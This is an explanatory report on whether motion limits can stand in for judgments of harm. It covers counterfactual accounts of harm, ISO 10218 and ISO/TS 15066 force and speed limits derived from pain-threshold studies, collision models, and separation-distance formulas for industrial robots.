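# Can the harmfulness of a physical action be judged from motion alone?

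## What motion and harm mean in this question

Robots that work near people have limits on how they move. A factory arm may have to stay below a set speed, press no harder than a set force, or stop when someone comes within a set distance. Engineers can check these limits with sensors and arithmetic, without knowing what the robot is doing or why. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of these safety rules, lists forces, velocities, accelerations, energy transfer and spatial constraints as their usual forms. Whether such limits can replace a judgment of harm depends partly on evidence about injuries and accidents, and partly on what "motion" and "harm" mean, since people use both words in more than one way.

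Take a blade that someone draws ten centimetres across a person's abdomen, at a steady speed and to a steady depth. In an operating theatre the hand belongs to a surgeon on the way to a ruptured appendix. In an alley it belongs to an attacker. Suppose the two strokes match to the millimetre and the millisecond. A recording of the blade's position over time would then be identical in both cases, and nobody could work out from it which stroke was the assault. (Writers on how people read one another's intentions have their own version, with Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde holding the scalpel.)

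### Motion

Kinematics describes a body's position, speed, acceleration and path through space, without the causes of its movement. Dynamics adds mass, force and energy, which can differ greatly between movements with the same kinematic record. A moving body has kinetic energy $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, so a one-kilogram gripper travelling at half a metre per second has 0.125 joules, and a ten-kilogram gripper on the same path at the same speed has 1.25 joules.

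Strictly, "motion alone" means kinematics. Most people in robot safety use the phrase loosely to cover dynamics as well, and they work that way in practice. For example, *Safety of machinery* (2025) is a draft revision of the basic standard for machine designers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its design measures include a low actuating force and a limit on the mass or velocity of moving parts, "and hence their kinetic energy". From here on, "motion limit" means a limit on speed, force, energy, distance or path that someone can check without knowing what the action is for.

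The loose sense of motion includes contact force, which depends on what the robot hits as well as on how it was moving. In the collision model that Zanella and colleagues set out, the robot and the body part are two masses, and a spring between them represents the tissue. The stiffer the spring, the larger the peak force at a given speed. Anyone who counts force as part of the motion is therefore including a fact about the person.

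### Harm as injury

The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health". A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The standard leaves out damage to domestic animals, property and the environment, so a robot that burns a kitchen has done no harm in this sense unless it also injures someone or damages their health. Other regulators define harm much more broadly. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, counts economic loss and disruption as harm, and notes that the term can extend to a failure to deliver a benefit.

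This report calls the narrower definition the injury sense of harm. It does not mention purpose, consent or what would otherwise have happened, so, read literally, it covers a surgeon's incision as much as an attacker's. Purpose becomes relevant later, when somebody decides which risks to accept. The July 2026 draft revision, as reproduced in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), keeps the old definition of harm and defines tolerable risk as a level that "is accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Machine designers therefore use context to decide how much injury to accept, but not to decide what counts as injury.

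### Harm as being worse off

Philosophers mostly start from the counterfactual sense of harm, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call this definition, known as the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted.

Richens and colleagues turn it into a quantity. They assume a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how each thing in the situation depends on its causes, and a utility function $U$ that scores outcomes for the person affected. They also pick a default action $\bar{a}$ to compare against, such as leaving the person alone or following standard clinical practice. For an action $a$ in circumstances $x$ with outcome $y$, the harm is

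$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Harm is calculated from the outcomes $y^*$ that the default might have produced. For each one in which the person would have done better, the size of the improvement is multiplied by the outcome's probability given everything that did happen, and the results are added up. Benefit is calculated the same way from the outcomes in which the person would have done worse.

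Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so outcome statistics cannot distinguish them, but their harm scores differ. Treatment 1 scores zero because it kills nobody, while treatment 2 scores 0.1 because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2).

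Call an objective "factual" if someone can compute it from the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome, without considering what would have happened otherwise. A penalty on speed or force is one example. Richens and colleagues also prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make pursuing it needlessly harmful, meaning that it would permit an action although another was at least as good for the person and less harmful. The proof needs a mild condition, that the person cares about the outcome and not only about which action the agent takes. It shows that such a change exists but not how likely it is, and a designer who knows the workplace well may have good reason to think it will not happen.

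*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default outcome score rather than a default action. An event harms someone if it leaves her below the default score and if, compared with some alternative, it caused a worse outcome rather than a better one. The harm is "strict" if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to an even worse outcome.

In one of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead that it will hit in eight seconds. Its designers allow a human driver ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence instead and injures its passenger, Bob. If the only other option was to carry straight on into a worse crash, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that he could have swerved clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes the option of alerting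 him, the harm is strict. The speed, the steering angle and the dent in the fence are the same in both cases. The difference is the option of alerting Bob, which doesn't appear in any record of the car's movement because the car didn't take it.

### Broken ribs and a restarted heart

Chest compressions can be harmful in one sense but not the other. A rescuer pushes hard and fast on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped. Several ribs break, but the heart restarts and the patient lives.

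A rescuer who breaks a rib while giving chest compressions has done harm in the sense of physical injury. Someone designing a machine to deliver the compressions would record a broken rib as a fairly likely injury of moderate severity and would presumably accept the risk.

The counterfactual sense compares the actual outcome with a default, which here is leaving the patient alone. In this example, death scores 0, survival with broken ribs 0.9 and survival unhurt 1. If the patient would certainly have died without compressions, the harm is 0 and the benefit is 0.9. If the heart had a one in ten chance of restarting unaided, the harm is a tenth of the 0.1 lost to the broken ribs, or 0.01, and the benefit is nine-tenths of 0.9, or 0.81. If the same rescuer gives compressions of the same depth and rate to a healthy man asleep on a bench and breaks the same ribs, the harm is 0.1 and the benefit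 is 0, because the man would have scored 1 if left alone.

The formalism can also reproduce the engineer's verdict. Richens and colleagues allow for a narrower question about "direct harm", which leaves out some of the routes by which an action affects the person. If the analyst holds the heart's recovery fixed and asks only what the pushing did to the chest, the harm to the cardiac patient is 0.1, the same as for the sleeper. In this example, at least, harm in the injury sense looks like a counterfactual comparison with the good effects held constant.

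Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, which they take from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. If the model contains only rescue and drowning, Veronica did no harm. If it also contains a rescue that spares the arm, the answer depends on the default. Betty is harmed if the default is being rescued unhurt, but not if it is drowning. Beckers and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the default and say that reasonable people can disagree. For chest compressions, the choice might reasonably depend on who is pushing. It seems fair to hold a calibrated machine to the standard of restarting the heart without breaking ribs, but much less fair to hold a frightened passer-by to it.

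Some statisticians think the whole approach is a mistake. Nobody ever observes what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment, and Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment decisions on such outcomes. For example, if treatment 2 above cured 82% of patients and killed 18%, it would save two more patients in every hundred than treatment 1. But its harm score would be 0.09, so a doctor who subtracted that score from the survival rate would get 0.73 for treatment 2 and 0.80 for treatment 1, and would prescribe treatment 1, even though more people die under it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, reach the same conclusion in general terms for policies where the outcome is death.

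This is a strong objection to giving counterfactual harm extra weight in a decision, but a weaker objection to the concept itself. In a later exchange with defenders of counterfactuals, Sarvet and Stensrud show in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that an analysis based only on experiments and one based on counterfactuals always agree about where there is harm. Both analyses require comparing what follows from acting with what follows from acting differently, and a trace of position or force does not provide the second. Philosophers still dispute counterfactual accounts of harm. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the LSE, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm there is no fact about whether the victim would have been better off.

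### Three claims about motion

People who defend motion limits, and people who attack them, often have different claims in mind. At least three are worth keeping apart.

1. Motion determines harm. Any two actions with the same motion do the same harm.
2. A motion limit gives a safe bound. Below the limit, and provided that stated conditions hold, injury stays acceptably unlikely.
3. Motion serves as a screening test. Actions with certain features of movement turn out harmful more often than others, often enough to deserve a closer look.

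The claim that motion determines harm is universal, so one pair of cases with the same motion and different harm is enough to refute it. The cardiac patient and the sleeper are such a pair. The claim also fails if harm means only injury. In that sense the two men are harmed alike, since both have broken ribs, but a robot arm can sweep the same path at the same speed holding either a sponge or a bread knife, and the knife can cause a much worse injury. Adding mass and force to the description doesn't solve the problem, because a blade and a rounded handle of equal weight, pressed on the skin with equal force, leave different marks.

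The same pairs do not refute the safe bound. Compressions that break ribs far exceed any limit meant for gentle contact, and a safe bound covers only actions below it. Refuting it would require actions that stay below the limit and meet the conditions but still injure people too often. The bread knife is a counterexample only if the conditions allow knives. Whether the bound holds therefore depends largely on those conditions. Zanella and colleagues describe safety as dependent on the environment, the task and what the people nearby do, even though they spend most of their review on the numerical limits.

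A safe bound can also be correct and still prevent useful actions. A limit low enough to protect the sleeper's ribs rules out saving the cardiac patient, and a robot that stays switched off meets every such limit, as Zanella and colleagues point out. The bound also covers only injury, not harm in the counterfactual sense. If a hospital robot is supposed to steady patients who stumble but stands still while one falls, its speed and force are zero, yet it has harmed her relative to the default of steadying her. No limit on motion, however low, can therefore cap harm of that kind.

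Screening is expected to have exceptions. A monitor that flags every hard push on a chest will flag a rescuer giving chest compressions, and someone will have to check and clear the rescuer. The monitor is still useful if assaults and accidents are much more common among the pushes it flags than among the rest, and if checking the false alarms doesn't take too much work. Only counts over many cases can settle whether it meets those conditions, and a clever pair of examples is almost irrelevant.

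Three positions on how to protect people have developed around these claims. The first is to limit a robot's force, speed, distance and path, because an engineer can verify those limits before anyone gets hurt. The second is that the robot should also consider the objects, people and circumstances around it, since no force limit will keep it from serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) takes this position. The third is that the robot should work out the purpose of an action, on the grounds that purpose distinguishes a surgeon from an attacker.

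## The case for limiting force and speed at contact

Engineers who defend motion limits usually claim only that contact within those limits is safe, not that motion determines harm. Their main argument is practical. Before anyone works beside a robot, they can press it against a sensor and measure the force. Another engineer with the same kind of sensor should get a similar result, and neither has to guess what anyone intends.

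Such limits also suit the way engineers build protective equipment. A safety function is a part of a control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as the circuit that stops an arm when it moves too fast. Machinery standards grade these functions from a to e by how rarely they fail dangerously, and most industrial robots need grade d. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) says that one way to reach it is to keep dangerous failures below $4.43\times10^{-7}$ per hour, or about one in 260 years of continuous running. That is demanding, but a speed monitor only has to compare a measurement with a stored number, and engineers know how to estimate the failure rate of parts that do that.

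Power and force limiting is the method that lets a moving robot touch a person, as long as force and pressure stay below set values for each region of the body. Early versions stopped the arm after detecting a collision from its motor currents. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that stopping on contact mostly reduces how hard the arm presses afterward, and does less to reduce the force of the first impact. Engineers therefore have to limit the arm's speed in advance, by working out how fast it can move without hitting too hard.

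### From pain thresholds to force limits

Limiting force at contact requires deciding how much force is too much. Germany's industrial accident insurers published recommended limits in 2009 and revised them in 2011. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) explains that the limits came from a literature review and were meant to rule out bleeding wounds, broken bones and other lasting damage to the skeleton. Muttray and colleagues thought the limits were only a rough guide, because so little was known about what happens when a robot hits or squeezes someone.

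Their own study, run at the University of Mainz between 2011 and 2014, replaced some of the guesswork with measurements. They tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A machine pressed a blunt metal probe with a 1.4-square-centimetre face against 29 places on the body. The force rose steadily, and the pain threshold was the lowest force the person found painful. A film on the probe also recorded the peak pressure, because the same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area.

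Researchers measure pain to help prevent injury partly because, as Zanella and colleagues note, there are hardly any accurate figures for mild injuries. Most estimates come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Pain usually starts before injury does, so a limit near the onset of pain should leave some margin. The Mainz results support this, at least for slow pressing. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), which paid for the study, reports 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements in its summary, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The bruises occurred in ten people, on the pelvis, thigh or calf, and none appeared in the first round of testing. DGUV concludes that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping forces on healthy people, but warns that the result does not readily carry over to sick people.

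Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the chewing muscle, half of the subjects felt pain at 15 newtons or less, about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. At the pad of the index finger, the median threshold was 58 newtons, but the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 35 or below and the least sensitive tenth only above 102. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. Anyone who turns this spread into a single limit has to decide how many people it can be allowed to hurt, which can't be settled by measurement. Once the committee has decided, the engineer on the factory floor can apply the limit without revisiting the decision.

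ISO used the Mainz results and the older German recommendations in its 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which lists a force limit and a pressure limit for each region of the body. For sustained pressing on the back of the hand, the force limit is 140 newtons, more than twice the median pain threshold at the fingertip. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by the standards committee member Matthias Umbreit, explains that force limits usually matter for broad contact, as with a padded arm, and pressure limits for edges and corners. The Mainz probe was small, so the pressure limit is more relevant to those results, which makes the gap between the force limit and the pain threshold less alarming.

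In February 2025 ISO moved most of the specification into a full standard, ISO 10218-2, and the limits became its Annex M. Zanella and colleagues report that the values did not change. The annex is "informative", so its limits are not binding on their own, but the main text refers to them. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that measuring contact forces and pressures is now compulsory. Since September 2026, manufacturers in the European Union who follow the standard can legally presume that their machines meet the safety requirements it covers.

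These numbers are less settled than their inclusion in a standard suggests. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes most of the limits in the 2016 specification as preliminary. Later studies tested more than 100 people, using a pendulum for impacts and a pressing device for pinches. DGUV reports that these studies produced new limits for both kinds of contact at all 29 places on the body. Fraunhofer IFF, the German research institute that worked on the new limits, also found that nobody had verified the specification's figures for body stiffness by experiment. It warned that combining the new limits with the old stiffness values would give wrong results and could endanger workers. Annex M still contains the older limits. A defender of motion limits can fairly reply that researchers were able to identify the weak numbers and measure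 better ones.

### Free and clamped contact

How much force a person can tolerate depends partly on whether the body part that is hit can move away. In free contact, which standards call transient, a robot arm bumps into a body part, which then moves away. In clamped contact, which standards call quasi-static, the body part is trapped, as when a robot presses a hand against a table.

The Mainz team measured only slow pressing, so its thresholds apply most directly to clamped contact. For free contact lasting less than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the clamped values, because there is evidence that tissue tolerates a brief load better than a long one. It raises the limit for both the hand and the chest from 140 to 280 newtons, but allows no such increase for the skull, forehead or face.

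One accident can include both kinds of load. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limit for the back of the hand as 280 newtons during the first half-second of contact and 140 newtons after that. A robot arm that hits a hand and keeps pressing therefore has to stay within both limits, and stopping quickly helps mainly with the lower one.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

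Before a collision, a robot's controller can regulate the robot's speed but not the force of the impact. The collision model described earlier, with two masses and a spring, relates speed to force, and Zanella and colleagues work through it in full.

The robot has effective mass $m_R$, meaning the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of contact. It travels at speed $v$ towards a body part of effective mass $m_H$, which is at rest. The spring between them has stiffness $k$. After they touch, the robot slows down, the body part speeds up and the spring shortens. The force peaks when the spring is at its shortest, and at that moment both masses are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as

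$$v_*=\frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$$

The kinetic energy before contact was $\frac{1}{2}m_Rv^2$, and at peak compression it is $\frac{1}{2}(m_R+m_H)v_*^2$. Subtracting one from the other gives the energy that has gone into the tissue:

$$\Delta K=\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_Rm_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

The quantity $\mu$ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring compressed by a distance $x$ pushes back with force $F=kx$ and stores energy $\frac{1}{2}kx^2$, which is the same as $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ at its permitted maximum, gives the highest speed at which the robot may arrive:

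$$\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2=\frac{F^2}{2k}\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

If the person is moving too, $v$ is the speed at which the two approach each other.

According to *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023), the specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and the hand 0.6 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre. Effective mass can differ from a body part's weight. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a thigh, which weighs about 9.8 kilograms but counts as 75, because a standing person's leg can't recoil without taking the rest of the body along. The specification approximates the robot's effective mass by adding the load to half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has an effective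 mass of 12 kilograms.

If this arm hits a hand that is free to move, the reduced mass is 12 × 0.6 ÷ 12.6, or 0.571 kilograms. Multiplying that by a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre gives about 42,900, and the square root of that is 207. Dividing the 280-newton limit by 207 gives a maximum speed of 1.35 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. The table compares this with two other collisions involving the same arm.

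| Contact | Effective mass of body part | Reduced mass | Stiffness | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest, free | 40 kg | 9.23 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | cannot move | 12 kg | 75 N/mm | 140 N | 0.15 m/s |

The arm has to approach the chest at less than half the speed allowed for the hand, even though both have the same force limit and the chest is softer. This is because the chest, unlike the hand, is too heavy to be pushed out of the way.

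Zanella and colleagues treat an immovable body part as infinitely heavy. Applied to the clamped hand, this makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's own 12 kilograms, and the permitted speed drops to about a ninth of the speed for a free hand. Even with the higher limit of 280 newtons for the first half-second, the permitted speed would be only about 0.30 metres per second.

The permitted speed depends on the person's situation. The same arm on the same path is allowed to move nine times as fast if there is no table behind the person's hand. A speed sensor is enough to check the limit, but whoever chooses the limit has to know something about which part of the body the arm could hit and whether that part could get trapped.

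Engineers usually deal with this by assuming the worst case. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much this slows the Franka Emika Panda, a fairly light arm. Averaged over many postures and directions, its speed limit for contact without clamping was 2.2 metres per second for the hand or fingers and 0.22 for the face. If the controller can't detect which body part the robot might hit, the limit has to be set for the face, and for a clamped face if clamping is possible. Using the specification's simplified estimate of the robot's mass as well lowers the limit to 0.10 metres per second, about 5% of the speed allowed for a free hand. Most factories accept the slower robot because systems that track people are expensive and not yet reliable enough. They lose productivity, but the worst-case limit works without detecting which body part is at risk.

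### How cautious the formula is

Many robot engineers think the formula is too strict. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call the resulting speed limit "severely conservative". They object partly because the formula assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues reply that the bounce is irrelevant, and they seem to be right. The force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any rebound, so the derivation doesn't depend on it.

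The complaint about mass is stronger. Half the moving mass is a crude estimate of an arm's effective mass, which changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Benzi and colleagues find that the estimate is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. But Zanella and colleagues point out that in some postures the estimate is too low, and the formula then permits too much speed. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two commercial arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a measuring device at different points in their reach. The impact force varied by more than 100%, and it was higher near the robot's base and at lower heights. One speed limit for the whole workspace will therefore be too strict in some places and may be too loose in others.

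A more worrying error arises when a body part is clamped. The specification lowers the force limit for clamped contact but, as Zanella and colleagues observe, keeps the same collision formula, which assumes the body part can recoil. In the example above, dividing the 140-newton limit by 207 would give a permitted speed of 0.68 metres per second. If the hand were pinned to a table, the model predicts a peak force of about 640 newtons at that speed, more than four times the limit. A real robot arm might brake or flex and do less damage, but the error is still on the dangerous side, and Zanella and colleagues find it largest for the neck, arms and hands.

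It is also odd that a much heavier robot may move almost as fast against a free hand. If the arm in the example had an effective mass of 120 kilograms instead of 12, its permitted speed would fall only from 1.35 to 1.32 metres per second, because the reduced mass depends mostly on the light hand. Yet the arm would carry about 105 joules of kinetic energy instead of 11. In both cases only about half a joule goes into compressing the hand. The rest stays in the motion of the arm and the hand, and can do harm later if the hand hits a wall or the push knocks the person over.

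These faults are less serious because engineers don't have to rely on the formula alone. The 2025 standard requires the integrator, the company that builds the arm into a workplace, to measure the forces and pressures of the actual installation. Its Annex N describes how to do this with an instrument whose spring and padding imitate the body. IFA, DGUV's research institute, publishes a table for converting the readings, since the springs don't always match the stiffness of the relevant body part. A properly chosen test should reveal that a pinned hand would take far more than 140 newtons, whatever the calculation predicted. The integrator still has to choose the critical points to measure, which Hartmann and colleagues note takes experience. They also expect the measurements to make installations slower and more expensive to set up.

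### Robots rated by their numbers

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot arm by itself, and its 2025 edition gives a clear example of rating a hazard by motion. A robot belongs to Class I if its moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms, the point where a tool would attach can't move faster than 250 millimetres per second, and the arm can't push with more than 50 newtons. All other robots are Class II. The limits apply to what the arm is physically capable of, so a more powerful robot that software holds to 50 newtons is still Class II.

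In return, the safety functions of a Class I robot need only meet grade b, while those of Class II robots generally need grade d. Umbreit says the change corrects the old standard, which set the same requirements for every industrial robot regardless of size, including some too weak to pose a significant hazard.

In the model, a Class I arm with the full 10 kilograms of moving parts and no load has an effective mass of 5 kilograms. At its top speed it would hit a free hand with about 50 newtons and a pinned hand with about 150, which is slightly above the limit for sustained clamping but well below the limit for the first half-second. An unlucky situation, such as a pinned hand, makes contact with such an arm worse but not very dangerous, which is a good reason to ask fewer questions about the situation.

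Ferraro and colleagues state that 50 newtons is below the onset of pain for every area in the Mainz study. That is hard to reconcile with the study's results, in which half of the subjects felt pain in the chewing muscle at 15 newtons and nine in ten by 26. The pressure measurements don't support the claim either. The Class I test uses a contact area as small as half a square centimetre, where 50 newtons produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre. The median peak pressure at the chewing muscle's pain threshold was 66 newtons per square centimetre. A Class I robot could therefore hurt someone whose jaw it trapped, although pain at that level is not the same as injury.

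The classification also leaves out the tool. Part 1 covers an incomplete machine: an arm and its controls, with no tool attached. Adding a blade would make the arm more dangerous without changing its class. Ferraro and colleagues note that the required reliability depends on the tool and the job, and that a high-risk use needs safety functions of grade c or better. If the arm's stopping function has grade b and the tool's has grade c, and a safe stop needs both, the combination generally gets only grade b. An integrator who buys a Class I arm may therefore have to add protection before using it for hazardous work.

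### Why the application is collaborative and the robot is not

For years, manufacturers have sold light, rounded arms with force sensing as "collaborative robots", or cobots. In Part 2 of the revised standard, ISO (2025) drops the term and applies "collaborative" only to an application, which includes the arm, its tool, the objects it handles, its program and the machinery around it. The introduction explains how the same kind of application can carry different levels of risk, and contrasts a robot handling a small, hot metal bolt with one handling a large box of paper tissues. The bolt is the greater hazard because it can burn someone, even though the box is larger and heavier.

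The old name could also mislead buyers. Zanella and colleagues warn that people who believe a cobot is safe by design may not install adequate protection around it. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the introduction of the 2016 specification and now works for the robot maker Universal Robots, describes the change as a clarification. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), she explains that the 2011 edition only implied that it covered the parts being handled and the intended use, while the new one covers them explicitly.

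Hartmann and colleagues count 22 kinds of task, from commissioning to disposal, that the integrator must now consider in the risk assessment, up from 10. The integrator has to work out which contacts could occur, whether each would be free or clamped, and what force and pressure it would produce, with a specific assessment for contact with the head or face. If the force or pressure is too high, the integrator can reduce the speed, round an edge, soften a surface or enlarge the area of contact. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area allows twice the speed when pressure is the constraint. Sharp tools and workpieces concentrate the force in a small area, and how badly they injure people at permitted speeds has to be determined by experiment.

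In this standard, people set the force and speed limits after assessing the tool, the object and the workplace, so the robot doesn't have to judge these for itself. This is much easier to defend than a universal speed limit, but it depends on the workplace staying much as it was when the integrator assessed it. If someone replaces a foam block with a glass panel, the speed monitor will keep enforcing the same limit even though the assessment behind it is out of date.

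The standard is mostly limited to places where that kind of stability is plausible. It applies to industrial workplaces that keep the public out, and the people it protects are working adults. ISO excludes medical and healthcare robots, aids for people with physical impairments, household products, service robots that the public can approach, machines for lifting or carrying people, and police and military uses. It also excludes certain hazards inside the factory, such as those from loads like acid or molten metal and those from mounting an arm on a mobile platform.

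These boundaries fit the evidence fairly well. The Mainz subjects were healthy adults of about working age, none older than 66, and the study's summary cautions against applying the results to the sick. An engineer who used the 140-newton limit for a robot in a nursery or a care home would be relying on measurements from people quite unlike those at risk.

Even within a factory, the limits are mainly about collisions. Zanella and colleagues observe that current standards provide little guidance on prolonged contact, as when a robot guides a worker's arm or the two carry something together. Repeated loading can strain muscles and joints even if no single push exceeds a limit, and a formula for the peak force of one impact doesn't account for this cumulative strain.

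## The case for limiting distance and path

Force limits are designed for robots that will sometimes touch people. The alternative is to prevent any contact while the robot is moving. Speed and separation monitoring does this by measuring the distance to the nearest person and slowing or stopping the robot before the two could touch.

If limiting distance and path prevents contact, it matters much less whether the arm would have hit a hand or a face, or whether it is holding a sponge or a bread knife. The robot doesn't have to be small or padded. In Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, Clara Vu, a co-founder of the monitoring company Veo Robotics, explains that the method works with standard industrial robots and puts fewer restrictions on their tools, speeds and loads. The method may also save money. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration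 Scenario* puts the extra cost of a collaborative arm at 50% to more than 100%, and recommends adding sensors to an ordinary robot instead.

### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO's 2016 specification:

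$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person travels before the robot comes to rest. The robot travels $S_r$ before the brakes act and $S_s$ while braking. $C$ allows for reach, since a hand can get well past a sensor before the sensor responds. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* treats the robot's position error as negligible, at about a tenth of a millimetre. The person's position error is larger and depends on factors such as the scanner's resolution.

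Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to brake. If it brakes steadily, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so

$$S_h=1.6\times0.4=0.64,\qquad S_r=1\times0.1=0.10,\qquad S_s=\tfrac{1}{2}\times1\times0.3=0.15$$

The total is 0.89 metres before allowances. Adding 20 centimetres for reach and 5 centimetres for measurement error would bring it to 1.14 metres.

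Nearly three-quarters of the 0.89 metres comes from the person's movement, so delay increases the distance quickly. Every extra tenth of a second before the brakes act adds 26 centimetres. A faster robot also needs more distance, because it takes longer to brake and the person keeps walking in the meantime. With the same brakes, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 1.92 metres, while one moving at half a metre per second needs only 0.49. A robot that slows down as someone approaches can therefore keep working at closer range, and may not have to stop for someone who is only passing by.

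### How fast people approach

The formula is only as good as the walking speed it assumes. A new edition of ISO 13855, the ISO standard on where to place safeguards, came out in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the standard uses 2 metres per second for arms and hands and 1.6 for walking. A designer who gets a distance above half a metre with the higher speed may recalculate with the lower one, as long as the final distance is at least half a metre. In the example, the higher speed gives 1.05 metres, so 1.6 metres per second is acceptable.

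The new edition also has a formula for hazards that move towards the person. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, gives the extra distance as

$$S_M=v_0T-\frac{d}{2}t_m^2+\frac{a}{2}t_c^2$$

where $v_0$ is the machine's starting speed, $T$ the total response time, $d$ its deceleration, $t_m$ the braking time, $a$ its possible acceleration and $t_c$ the control system's response time. For a robot that isn't accelerating, this gives 0.25 metres in the example, the same as $S_r$ and $S_s$ together. The last term covers a robot that is still speeding up when the sensor detects someone. An acceleration of 5 metres per second squared would add 2.5 centimetres.

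ISO describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but the standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. Someone running at 4 metres per second who was detected 0.89 metres from the robot would hit it about 0.18 seconds later, while it was still moving at about 0.73 metres per second. Relying on ISO's approach speeds seems reasonable in a factory that bans running, but would be a poor choice in a house with a toddler.

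The standard also excludes anything the machine emits or drops, such as flying fragments, heat, fumes and falling parts. Keeping a person 0.89 metres from a robot does little to protect them from a load that slips out of its gripper at speed. A note in the standard gives a rotating laser beam as an example of a hazard that can travel even when the machine's parts don't. The distance therefore has to be measured to the hazard, and someone must first work out what the hazard is.

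### Zones and software boundaries

The simplest way to apply a distance limit is to fix it in advance. A light curtain is a row of beams across the entrance to a robot's work area, and breaking a beam stops the robot. The designer places the curtain far enough from the hazard that a person who walks through can't reach it before the robot stops. According to Pilz, engineers who measure the stopping time instead of calculating it use the longest of ten measurements.

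A light curtain detects people crossing it, but not people already inside the protected area. ISO therefore requires further measures against an unexpected restart wherever someone could stand entirely within that area. Unless other sensors monitor the area, the restart button has to be out of reach from inside it.

A software boundary restricts the robot's movement instead of the person's. The controller keeps the arm within a set region, which may be much smaller than its full reach, so people can work closer to the robot. The boundary must also allow for stopping distance, because the robot in the example would overshoot by 25 centimetres if it reacted only on reaching the boundary.

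Fixed zones are easy to check, because a beam is either broken or not. But they are always sized for the robot's worst-case speed and position, and they waste space. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares a fence, fixed sensors, and a safety space that moves with the robot for fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage. Some fasteners are hard to reach, so people and robots may both need to work on the same fuselage, which a fence makes difficult.

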